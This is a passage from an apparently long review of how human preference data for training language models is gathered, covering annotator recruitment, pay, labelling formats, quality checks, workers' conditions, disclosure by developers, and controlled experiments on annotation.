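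Anthropic and Meta used one judge per comparison because of their format. A worker wrote a message, saw two answers and picked one. In Anthropic's interface, the conversation then continued from the chosen answer, so a second person would have voted too late to affect it. Anthropic tried having workers review each other's conversations afterwards, but agreement between author and reviewer was a poor guide to quality, partly because people who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. Bai and colleagues therefore didn't filter workers by agreement, so workers didn't face the pressure to side with the majority that an agreement bonus creates.

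They did give an economic reason for checking so lightly. They hoped a diverse crowd would give the same return on investment as a smaller, more thoroughly validated dataset. This reason is also about cost, but it concerns quality control rather than the number of judges.

Repeated judgements returned when language models began supplying them. The Skywork team asked several models for verdicts, sampled each more than once, and merged the results into one label. Cheap machine labour made the repetition affordable, but the team used it to get a more reliable label rather than to record disagreement, so cost doesn't explain why the disagreement is missing from that dataset.

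Liu and colleagues write that annotating all of the tens of millions of remaining public pairs, even with machine labour, could be "prohibitively costly" and was also unnecessary. They kept a pair without rechecking it when their reward model was confident in the existing label. If the reward model and the label share a bias, this shortcut leaves the biased label in the dataset.

### Twenty or forty people

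OpenAI said it kept its team small to make communication easier. About 40 people working full-time could discuss hard cases with the researchers in a shared chat room. Managing a larger group would presumably have cost more.

The screening may have narrowed the range of opinion more than the number of contractors did. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI compared their choices with those of its researchers, aiming for at least 75% agreement. The company could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. Of the 19 contractors who answered a later survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

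OpenAI chose its labellers partly for agreeing with its researchers, but its own tests found little sign that this screening reduced dissent. Unscreened labellers from the same vendors agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened group did, at 77%, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Reward models trained on data from four fifths of the labellers predicted those labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining fifth's 69.6% of the time.

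Swapping the annotators changed little for a typical customer request, but such requests are mostly uncontroversial. Nearly half the prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and only about 1% of the reward model's training prompts asked for a moral judgement. An average over all the prompts can hide large differences between annotators on contested questions.

Anthropic recruited most of its workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It restricted the work to people in the US with a "master" qualification. Spot-checks had suggested that the general and international pools produced worse data, though Anthropic did not study this systematically. It then reviewed its most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations. If that share held across all of the roughly 160,000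 comparisons, the 20 workers made about 6,400 each on average.

Pay helped determine whose judgements filled the dataset. Anthropic's regular group had about 30 workers, half from MTurk, where it paid by the task, and half from the freelance platform Upwork, where it could pay by the hour. The MTurk half usually produced 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons, so the average MTurk worker contributed four to six times as many as the average Upwork worker. Bai and colleagues attribute this to MTurk workers opting in to more work and to pay that "incentivized quicker conversations". The effect of pay matches the theory of piece rates, but the researchers didn't measure whether quicker conversations led to different preferences.

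If one person in twenty holds a view, a random group of 20 people has a 36% chance of including nobody who holds it, and a random group of 40 has a 13% chance. Neither company's group was random, which can make the gaps larger. Among the 115 less regular workers who answered Anthropic's survey, 94 were white and one was Hispanic.

Meta's annotator pool is harder to judge. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, audited the public documents of six model families and found neither the number of annotators nor their demographics for Llama 2. Meta's researchers gave more detail about red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults. They reported that more than 350 people took part, from a range of professions and backgrounds. They also found that written answers from different vendors led to markedly different model performance, which makes the missing information about the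 preference annotators a greater loss.

*PLLuM* (2025) describes a Polish consortium that divided annotation work by subject. The consortium hired outside annotators through competitive procurement but gave them only neutral prompts, such as creative writing, factual questions and administrative queries, so they had no say in how the model handles contested matters.

OpenAssistant, an open project from 2023, relied on volunteers. This avoids wages but introduces another kind of selection, since only people with spare time and an interest in chatbots are likely to take part. When Meta tested reward models on its own annotators' helpfulness choices, OpenAssistant's model predicted 53.8% of them, barely better than chance, while Meta's predicted 63.2%. The gap can't be attributed to the volunteers, because the two reward models were also built on different language models and trained on different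 kinds of answers.

### What the form recorded, and what training kept

OpenAI asked its contractors to rank between four and nine answers to collect comparisons faster, which is close to a cost reason because contractors' time costs money. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but these carry less information than 36 separate comparisons could. Without ties, nine answers can be ordered in $9!$ ways, so the ranking carries at most $\log_2 9! \approx 18.5$ bits, all from one person. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

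Rankings of three or more answers could also, in principle, reveal hidden groups of annotators. OpenAI split the rankings into pairs and fitted one score to all annotators. It also dropped ties, although it had encouraged contractors to use them. The training method, rather than the price of annotation, caused this loss of information.

Anthropic similarly discarded information about the strength of its workers' preferences. It reduced the eight-point scale to a binary choice and excluded comparisons where the worker had picked the weakest available strength. Some of those pairs probably had nothing to choose between them, but in others two good qualities may have conflicted.

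Meta shows that a developer can use preference strength without changing much else. Its annotators marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The researchers then added a margin $m$ to the usual penalty:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

The margin is larger when the annotator saw a larger difference between the two answers. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one. The penalty is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training with the margin pushes the two scores further apart. Meta found that adding the margin improved the helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs where one answer was clearly better.

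Meta said it used two-way comparisons mainly to collect as diverse a set of prompts as possible. We can only infer that cost played a part, but the inference is strong, because a more detailed form reduces the number of prompts only if annotators' time is limited. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. If the form had taken three times as long, Meta would have needed three times the labour or collected roughly 950,000 fewer comparisons.

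The Skywork team chose pairs for a different reason. It believed that scoring each answer separately can work better, but it was using both people and language models as judges, which saved money, and it saw no practical way to hold them to the same standard.

Some gaps in the data came from the question workers were asked. To collect harmlessness data, Anthropic told workers to provoke the model and then choose the *more* harmful of two answers, because this suited its other research on harmful behaviour. The data therefore rarely showed a good way to handle a dangerous request. Bai and colleagues compare this missing skill to a hostage negotiator's, and they think its absence partly explains why their models struggled to be both helpful and harmless. They advise other developers to have workers choose the better answer instead. This is a rare case of developers tracing a missing value to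 the form they gave workers, though they don't mention cost as the cause.

Company policy removed other judgements. Meta excluded from its safety data any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. The researchers said they believed people would prefer safer answers, although in any pair excluded by this rule, an annotator had preferred the unsafe one. A company may have good reasons to overrule its annotators on safety, but doing so doesn't save money, since the judgement costs the same whether or not the company uses it.

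### Naming a value is cheap, and checking it is not

The instruction sheets cover a fairly small set of values. For its final evaluations, OpenAI told labellers to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. These criteria included clear writing, awareness that users live in different countries, and kindness and respect towards others. In borderline cases, labellers were to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That role suits some requests better than others, since someone deciding how to criticise a colleague's report may prefer the advice a friend would give.

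The labels that trained InstructGPT put helpfulness first, but for most tasks the evaluation sheet put truthfulness and harmlessness above it. Ouyang and colleagues say that the evaluation order reflected what they really cared about, but that using it in training would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse, which they left for later. The model therefore learned from a ranking of values that its makers didn't hold, and they attribute this to unfinished design work rather than the price of annotation.

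Anthropic gave its workers more freedom. They chose the more "helpful and honest" answer, or the more harmful one in red-teaming, and mostly decided for themselves what those words meant. Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training technique, not define the terms. Longer instructions also asked for politeness, friendliness and humility, with empathy for personal troubles and brevity for practical questions. On about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers suspected that this sample was unusually hard. Even so, the result suggests that the workers' judgments of what was "helpful" often differed from the researchers'.

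Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. At Skywork, a language model drafted a list of desirable qualities and a short guideline for every prompt, and annotators corrected these drafts for the pairs they verified by hand. This makes tailored instructions almost free, but it also means that the initial criteria for a good answer come from the model.

Adding a value to an instruction sheet takes little more than a sentence, and that sentence may have a large effect. OpenAI told its labellers to reward epistemic humility, or honest admission of uncertainty. InstructGPT then hedged too much. For example, its answer to a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball into a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody could predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that their instruction was partly responsible, but they didn't test this by training a model without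 it.

Asking workers to value honesty doesn't ensure that they check for it. Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful", and its longer instructions asked them to check specific factual claims. But the researchers didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. A worker paid by the task earns nothing extra for the few seconds it takes to test a link.

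The reward model learned something similar. In a separate test, its three most confident mistakes all favoured a polished but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the worst of these mistakes, and possibly the others, involved a human-written example, while the model was trained on model-written answers. Still, developers can ask for honesty at no cost, but they have to pay for the time it takes to recognise it. The Skywork protocol also suggests this, since it required a search engine for factual questions and produced a much better reward model than quick judgements did.

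### What companies stopped publishing

Most of what outsiders know about the big companies' annotators comes from these early papers. Chalkidis found nothing more in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models about how the company hired or prepared its labellers. Anthropic's later documents mention outside data platforms and the kinds of task their workers do, but not how much preference data they supplied. He found nothing on who the annotators were for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, or how many comparisons they made. The stated aims of all six model families are still helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, sometimes with additions such as conciseness in Qwen 2.5.

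Contracts are one reason developers disclose so little about their data. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, vendors' default terms often forbid buyers to release the data they have bought. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. The largest recent releases of preference data he knows of are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

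Old public datasets stay in use because new labels are scarce. Meta used such datasets to start training its reward models while its own labels were still arriving, then kept them because they did no visible harm and might help the models generalise. They made up just over half of the 2.9 million comparisons it had available. Meta trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness data, so the choices of American gig workers hired by Anthropic helped shape Meta's model.

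The broadest measure of disclosure is an annual index that scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives 13 companies an average score of about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

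In 2023, every company in the index was opaque about data labour. Scores in this area improved in 2024, partly because companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, which raises a score without revealing anything about annotators. The 2025 edition merged the data labour indicators into a group of 12 on how companies acquire data, which includes the instructions that workers receive. Companies tended to score poorly on this group.

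Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last by 2025.

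## Interviews and reporting: how working conditions enter the labels

Developers now disclose so little about their annotators that outsiders learn about the job mostly from interviews annotators give to researchers and journalists. These interviews cover the stage between signing a contract and delivering a dataset, which developers' papers barely describe. Annotators explain which pressures they work under, but the interviews can't establish how many labels those pressures changed, because none of the studies compares labels made under pressure with labels made without it.

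### How a client's wishes reach the annotator

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) gives the closest look inside annotation firms. It draws on several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that label images for clients. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, at the Argentine minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The other, in Sofia, had about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture.

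In Buenos Aires the researchers watched a team label without instructions, which was unusual. A large local company, which was trying out several vendors before signing a contract, asked the team to count the vehicles entering a petrol station and to invent the categories. The annotators found this freedom uncomfortable and worried about what the client expected. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said Nati, who checked the quality of the team's work. To save time, each annotator counted only one kind of vehicle, which meant that nobody else would notice a mistake. Nati said the client would not accept the cost of cross-checking.

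This is about as direct an account as the literature offers of how a budget affects annotators' judgement. The client's budget didn't allow for a second opinion, so the label rested on a single guess about what the client wanted.

Staff at both firms and managers interviewed at three larger vendors defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects. Miceli and colleagues conclude that clients decide what the data means and that managers, reviewers and quality analysts pass this down. Most annotators called the labels obvious and didn't feel that anyone was imposing anything on them. The researchers take this as a sign that workers have fully accepted the client's authority. For many of the tasks, a simpler explanation is that the labels were obvious, since there isn't much to dispute about a dented car door. The interviews in Sofia were also in English, which many of the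 annotators spoke poorly, so the lack of objections there is weak evidence either way.

*Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) describes a similar hierarchy in India. The researchers worked at Google, a large buyer of labels. All 12 of the engineers and other practitioners they interviewed ranked data quality and cost as their top two concerns. Most knew little or nothing about who labelled their data or how vendors trained the labellers.

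In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) examined outsourced data work in Venezuela and Argentina, and had access to clients' written instructions. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a 2025 survey of US data workers, including people who rate chatbots. AWU-CWA is a union that organises workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably brought in more people with grievances than a random sample would have.

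| Study | People | Main kind of work | What the researchers saw themselves | What rests on people's accounts or on interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli and colleagues | 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers, mainly in Buenos Aires and Sofia | Labelling images | Briefings, written instructions and teams at work | Why annotators accept the client's labels |
| Wang and colleagues | 25 annotators in India, 10 industry experts in six countries, 12 practitioners | Images for self-driving cars | Two demonstrations of annotation tools | Targets, rejected work and pressure from managers |
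| Miceli and Posada | 41 workers, 6 managers and 8 clients | Outsourced data work of many kinds | 210 instruction documents, and the platforms themselves | That poverty makes workers obedient |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 survey responses, 15 of them followed by interviews | Rating search results and chatbots, among other jobs | Only the answers | That poor conditions make AI systems riskier |

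Most of the detailed evidence therefore concerns pictures of roads and cars. Applying it to preference data requires a further inference, because annotators comparing two pieces of advice have no correct outline to trace.

### Time limits favour what shows at a glance

Managers at the Indian firms set a daily target by timing annotators on a sample of the work, then raised it once most people could reach it. One annotator's target rose from 30 images a day to 40, then 50, then 65. Over an eight-hour day, that cuts the time per image from 16 minutes to just over 7. The target was the same for drawing a few boxes as for segmentation, which requires marking every part of the image. Annotators told Wang and colleagues that they preferred the quick tasks, which the researchers attribute to the targets rather than to laziness.

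Workers in the US describe the same time pressure. Many respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey have an official estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who do said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Some who rated AI answers were frustrated that they couldn't give the nuanced feedback that might have improved the tool, a complaint about the feedback format as much as about time.

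Low pay makes it harder to turn such tasks down. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks to appear, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid anything for this time. Eight unpaid hours a week would reduce the median worker's effective wage to $11.76 an hour. Someone in that position also has good reason to finish tasks quickly.

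Google's raters are the best-documented case. In 2023, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, raters who had judged search results began choosing the better of two chatbot answers. They had 60 seconds to several minutes for each task, and some said they guessed because they had no time to check. At 240 words a minute, reading two 120-word answers would take all of a 60-second task. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* put the lowest pay for similar work at $14 an hour.

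By 2025 Google was relying on thousands of US raters hired through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned contractor. That September, the Guardian reported that one rater's time per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, Tangermann's summary of the Guardian's findings, gives hourly wages of $16 to $21. At those rates, the cut would have lowered the wage cost of a task from between $8 and $10.50 to between $4 and $5.25. Raters without special expertise were checking answers about astrophysics and medicine. One said she felt pressure to work faster while editing material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and pictured a patient in a parked car searching for that information.

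A rater can judge in a few minutes whether an answer is fluent, polite and well laid out. Checking its facts and working out whether its advice would suit the asker's situation take longer. Nobody outside Google has compared ratings made under the two time limits, so the effect on the labels is an inference. A rule change in December 2024 makes that inference more plausible.

GlobalLogic's raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it, for instance in coding or mathematics. TechCrunch obtained new internal guidance that removed this option. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about their lack of knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if much of it was missing or if it contained harmful material that required a consent form.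 One contractor objected that skipping had been a way to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and a spokesperson said that a rater without the relevant expertise could still comment on formatting. This is a reasonable defence of the rule, but it also implies that raters may judge an answer by its format when they can't judge its content. Suppose ten people compare two answers about a drug, and only two of them know enough to spot the dangerous one. If those two choose the safe answer and the other eight choose the one with neater headings, 80% of the votes go to the dangerous answer. A reward model would learn the same preference as if 80% of people sincerely cared more about headings than about safety. The raters' notes could prevent this if someone uses them.

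Google also said in 2024 and 2025 that these ratings don't directly affect its algorithms and only help it measure how well its systems work. If so, the ratings can still affect which version of a model Google keeps, but they influence the model's values less directly than training labels do. Google has not said that it dropped the skipping option to save money, though finding a qualified rater for every prompt would cost more than using whoever is available.

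### Acceptance rules reward the expected answer

Annotators usually have to satisfy a checker. At the Indian firms, a quality analyst inspected every label, a senior analyst re-inspected a sample, and a project manager looked at the result before delivery. Accuracy by then was around 98%, and some firms demanded no errors. Rejected images came back the next morning and didn't count towards that day's target, so an annotator who gave an unexpected label spent time on the same image twice.

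On crowdwork platforms, workers can also lose their fee when their work is rejected. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025. It reports that workers often describe subjective answers as unwelcome, because departing from the instructions leads to rejected payments and penalties across the platform. It argues that this "refusal to pay for dissent" manufactures consensus. The phrase describes the incentive well, but the review doesn't estimate how often workers give in to it.

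The sums involved are small but matter to the people earning them. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who labels data from her home in Colombia, earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task, according to *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn. Suppose a task pays 25 cents only if a checker accepts the answer, checkers accept only the answer they would have given, and 80% of them prefer the gentle reply to the blunt one. An annotator can then expect 20 cents for choosing the gentle reply and 5 cents for choosing the blunt one. One who prefers the blunt reply therefore loses an average of 15 cents by answering honestly, compared with 6 cents under the agreement bonus considered earlier.

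In the same report, Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller and union official, said workers could put in long hours and sometimes receive nothing. AFP reported that Remotasks, a subsidiary of the vendor Scale AI, paid about one cent for tasks that could take several hours. Scale AI replied that it makes its pay bands clear and matches or exceeds the minimum wage wherever it operates. The one-cent rate and the minimum-wage claim can't both be true of the same tasks, and the report doesn't establish which is correct.

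Rewarding annotators for correctly guessing what a checker wants does no harm when a question has a right answer, because the best guess is usually the truth. But when the task is to judge advice on a family quarrel, the best guess is whatever the annotator imagines the checker or the checker's client believes.

This kind of agreement is also expensive. The Indian firms had one quality analyst for every four or five annotators. If analysts earned the same as annotators, the first round of checks alone would add 20–25% to the wage bill, enough to buy an independent second opinion on a fifth to a quarter of the items. The client in Buenos Aires refused to pay for a second look, but clients of the Indian firms were paying for one on every label and using it to remove disagreement. That is sensible for road signs. If a developer buys preference data on the same terms, disagreement is missing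 from the dataset because the checks remove it, not because recording it would cost too much.

Acceptance rules can also affect which questions enter a dataset. In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a contributor to a platform for mathematicians says that writers earned nothing for a proposed problem if the model solved it quickly. This rule pushes even well-paid experts to write questions that models fail, whether or not anyone needs the answers.

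Fear of dismissal may add to the pressure. GlobalLogic fired almost 250 people in September 2025 after several had complained about pay discrepancies, AFP reported. Google said GlobalLogic is responsible for its employees' working conditions, according to Tom's Hardware. GlobalLogic had declined to comment when The Nation (2025) covered its workers' demands for fairer pay that spring. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) includes contractors' accounts of dismissals they couldn't understand. People who don't know why their colleagues lost their jobs have a reason to stay close to the expected answer, though none of these reports shows that anyone changed a rating because of it.

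Journalists hear from only a few of these workers. The Christian Science Monitor based its 2024 account of GlobalLogic on half a dozen people, while an organiser estimated in The Nation that Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. People who are content with the job have less reason to call a reporter. Some workers in the union's own survey valued the remote work and flexible hours, especially those with disabilities or caring duties.

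### When the client's categories replace the worker's

At the Sofia firm, Miceli and colleagues followed a project to label faces for a facial recognition system. The client emailed a few lines of instructions. Annotators had to mark each face as male or female, put it in an age group, and choose one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. Nearly all the firm's workers were refugees from the Middle East, and the list had no entry for people from that region.

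Nobody raised this as a problem. Ali, the annotator who managed the project, said it was the only one nobody had asked him anything about. An intern thought the firm lacked a shared vocabulary for explaining such categories to the refugees. The founder considered the project controversial but doubted clients would spend time or money on questions of bias. When in doubt, she said, "we usually obey everything that they say". Discussing the categories would have added to the cost of annotation, but that cost can't explain the list itself, because adding an eighth ethnicity would have cost almost nothing.

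Workers who do object may not change anything. One Indian annotator told Wang and colleagues about a client who rejected a batch because the team hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guidelines. The annotator pointed out that the distinction sometimes made no difference, for example where a fence would keep the car away from the verge anyway. The people who heard this objection dismissed it as laziness. Only one of the 25 annotators described a client adopting a suggestion, which was for a magnifying-glass icon in the labelling tool.

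Researchers who commission labels can also define error by what they want. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which includes interview questions for such researchers, calls a label a "mismatch" when it is not one the researcher would want assigned to the data. The questions go on to separate plain mistakes from cases where several labels could be correct. Under this definition, though, an annotator who fully understands the item but disagrees with the researcher has still produced a mismatch.

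An early case from OpenAI shows how the harms a client lists in a contract can limit what a safety system detects. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that workers in Kenya, employed by the vendor Sama, had labelled toxic text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. The contracts listed sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The labels helped to train a filter that detects such text, so they were not preference data. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the material had left them mentally scarred. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Sama said that the $12.50 an hour it received from OpenAI also had to cover overheads and supervisors.

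OpenAI decided what counted as harmful before anyone in Nairobi read a passage. The three harms it chose were an obvious place to start, and few people anywhere would object to them. But a worker who thought it harmful to teach young people to humiliate their elders could not have recorded that unless the passage also fell under one of the three headings.

### What a more diverse workforce would change

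A common proposal is to recruit annotators from more countries and backgrounds so that models learn a wider range of values. The proposal has some support, because annotators' backgrounds can change their labels when they use their own judgement. Munir and colleagues cite a study of social media posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which community members marked more posts as aggressive than student annotators did.

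The workplace studies suggest that they often don't. Suppose a share $d$ of the annotators would sincerely choose the blunt reply, and that on a share $g$ of the labels, annotators put aside their own view and give the gentle answer they think the client wants. Then

$$\text{share of labels favouring bluntness} = (1 - g)\,d$$

If annotators always follow their own view, recruiting more widely so that $d$ rises from 20% to 40% raises the blunt share of the labels from 20% to 40%. If they defer to the client on 80% of labels, the same recruitment raises that share only from 4% to 8%, so the developer pays for a 20-point change in the workforce but gets a 4-point change in the data.

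How much annotators defer depends on what the developer wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement, those who supply independent evidence, and those who have some authority to decide for the wider public. In the first role, a diverse workforce may catch more mistakes, but it adds no new values if everyone follows the instructions. OpenAI's screening of contractors for agreement with its researchers fits that role. The paper places Anthropic's early project in the second, because the company relied on the "wisdom of the crowd". By contrast, Miceli and Posada found that clients in Latin America used instructions to impose their own way of classifying the data. A diverse workforce can contribute more to a project like Anthropic's, which left workers to decide what "helpful" meant.

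Vendors also use "diversity" loosely. Annotators at the Indian firms typically stayed for 12 to 18 months, and the companies saw this turnover as a way to keep the workforce diverse. But Wang and colleagues point out that firms keep hiring similar people if their criteria don't change. All 25 annotators in their study had degrees in engineering or technology, because employers used a degree as a quick test of literacy and computer skills. Some firms also preferred beginners because they accepted lower pay.

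Hiring annotators in many countries is therefore poor evidence that the labels reflect those countries' values. Vendors hire in Kenya, Venezuela and India partly because wages there are low, and a client can send annotators in all three countries the same instructions and list of acceptable answers. Interviews can't measure $g$. Measuring it would take controlled tests in which similar people judge the same pairs under different instructions or pay.

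## Experiments on annotators: format, pay, assistance and consistency

Researchers have run controlled experiments on annotators, though seldom at the scale of a commercial preference project. They change one condition of the work, such as the question or the instructions, and measure how the labels change. Only one of the experiments below varied pay. The others varied things that affect the cost of annotation, such as annotators' time or help from a language model.

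### Ratings against choices

Whether annotators rate answers or compare them can affect which of two answers wins. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected about 6,000 human judgements of short answers written by Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between two answers or called them equal. The researchers turned the ratings into choices, so that a 5 beats a 4, and compared these with the direct choices on 500 pairs. The ratings and direct choices conflicted on 58% of the pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks, the figure was 59.4%.

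Format probably doesn't explain all of this. Two answers that both score 6 count as equal, so choosing either one in a direct comparison registers as a conflict. People also disagree when the format is the same. A fourth annotator's choice matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side said "equal".

Whether annotators rate answers or choose between them seems to change what they look for. Bansal and colleagues closely examined cases where the two formats gave conflicting results, and found that annotators gave higher ratings to denser answers but preferred accuracy when comparing two answers directly. The format also affected which system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of several Alpaca answers. When people evaluated the results by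 choosing, the choice-trained system led plain Alpaca by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one led by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the choice-trained system led by 4 points and the rating-trained one by 5. A developer who uses the same format to train and test a model may therefore overestimate how much it has improved.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 51 practising lawyers. On some legal tasks, a lawyer scored three documents against a rubric, a list of criteria that other legal experts had written for that task. On other tasks, the lawyer chose between the documents in pairs. The researchers had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write each document at an excellent, good or intermediate level, so they knew the intended order. The lawyers' choices matched that order 66.9% of the time and their rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the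 time, where chance would give 50%. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. The researchers valued the time of lawyers recruited through the data company Snorkel AI at $125 an hour. At that rate, a choice costs about $4 and a rubric score about $10.

The cheaper format looks better on both counts, but much of its lead may come from a preference for longer documents. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker document in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and returning lawyers judged 300 of these comparisons. The researchers estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the choices' advantage over chance. If that share holds for all the pairs, choices would match the intended order only about 56% of the time without the effect of length. That is close to the figure for rubrics, though length may have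 raised that figure too. Good legal work often has to be long, so a preference for length isn't always a mistake. But a reward model trained on these choices could easily learn that longer is better.

The rubrics may also have been poor. On about three quarters of the criteria, documents of different quality received the same score, so criteria that distinguished between them better might have improved the results. Yang and colleagues don't conclude that rubrics fail in general, and rubrics at least record why one document scored higher than another.

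Another weakness of ratings is that people use scales differently. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one annotator's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores at the top or bottom of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Annotators agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs.

### Clear rules and a bonus

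The pay experiment used a task with a right answer. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people on Prolific to mark 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for wheelchair users. One group received detailed rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail. Another received incomplete rules, and a third received only a general standard, that wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help. Half of each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

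| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |

Rules raised accuracy more cheaply than the bonus did. Compared with the general standard, rules added nearly 11 percentage points and took 15% more time. The bonus added about 2 points and took 27% more time, and the bonus itself also had to be paid. Laux and colleagues didn't measure the cost of writing the rules, but a developer pays it only once, however many images are labeled.

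However, one of the researchers had decided the correct answers by applying the same detailed rules. Suppose a photograph shows a gentle ramp without a handrail. Someone following the general standard might reasonably think a wheelchair user could manage it alone, but the researchers would count that as an error. The results fit this explanation. On entrances that the rules classed as inaccessible, people with the general standard were right 60% of the time and people with the rules 76%. Differences on the accessible entrances were small. Laux and colleagues reply that differing interpretations aren't desirable for accessibility, that they drew the rules from German building codes, and that people who had the rules still made mistakes. They also accept that rules can do harm where varied views are valuable.

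The result may therefore not carry over to preference data. If 80% of annotators prefer the gentle reply to the blunt one, a rule that says "prefer the gentler reply" could raise measured accuracy from 80% to nearly 100%. The annotators would not know any more about good advice, and the labels would no longer include the minority's view.

An accuracy bonus raises the same difficulty. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 MTurk workers label tweets for misogynistic hate speech and measured accuracy as agreement with expert labels. Workers' political leanings and sexist attitudes significantly affected their accuracy, so a bonus for accuracy would partly reward workers for their political views. A company that has already decided what counts as misogyny may want that, but it would then be paying workers to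 apply its own policy.

Paying for more qualified annotators has a mixed effect. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts on 10,461 pairs of answers from the MultiPref dataset. The two groups disagreed substantially on individual pairs, and two experts judging the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. But both groups ranked the six models that wrote the answers in the same order, so a developer who only wants to know which model is best may save money by hiring crowdworkers. The choice of annotators matters more for a reward model, which learns from the individual pairs.

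### Suggestions from a language model

Another way to save money is to have a language model propose labels and ask people to check them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. Most of the work used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family, each excerpt contained. Five people judged each excerpt, either unaided or with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

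The suggestions didn't save time. Unaided annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt and assisted ones took between 66 and 91, though they also had to answer a short question about how helpful the suggestions were.

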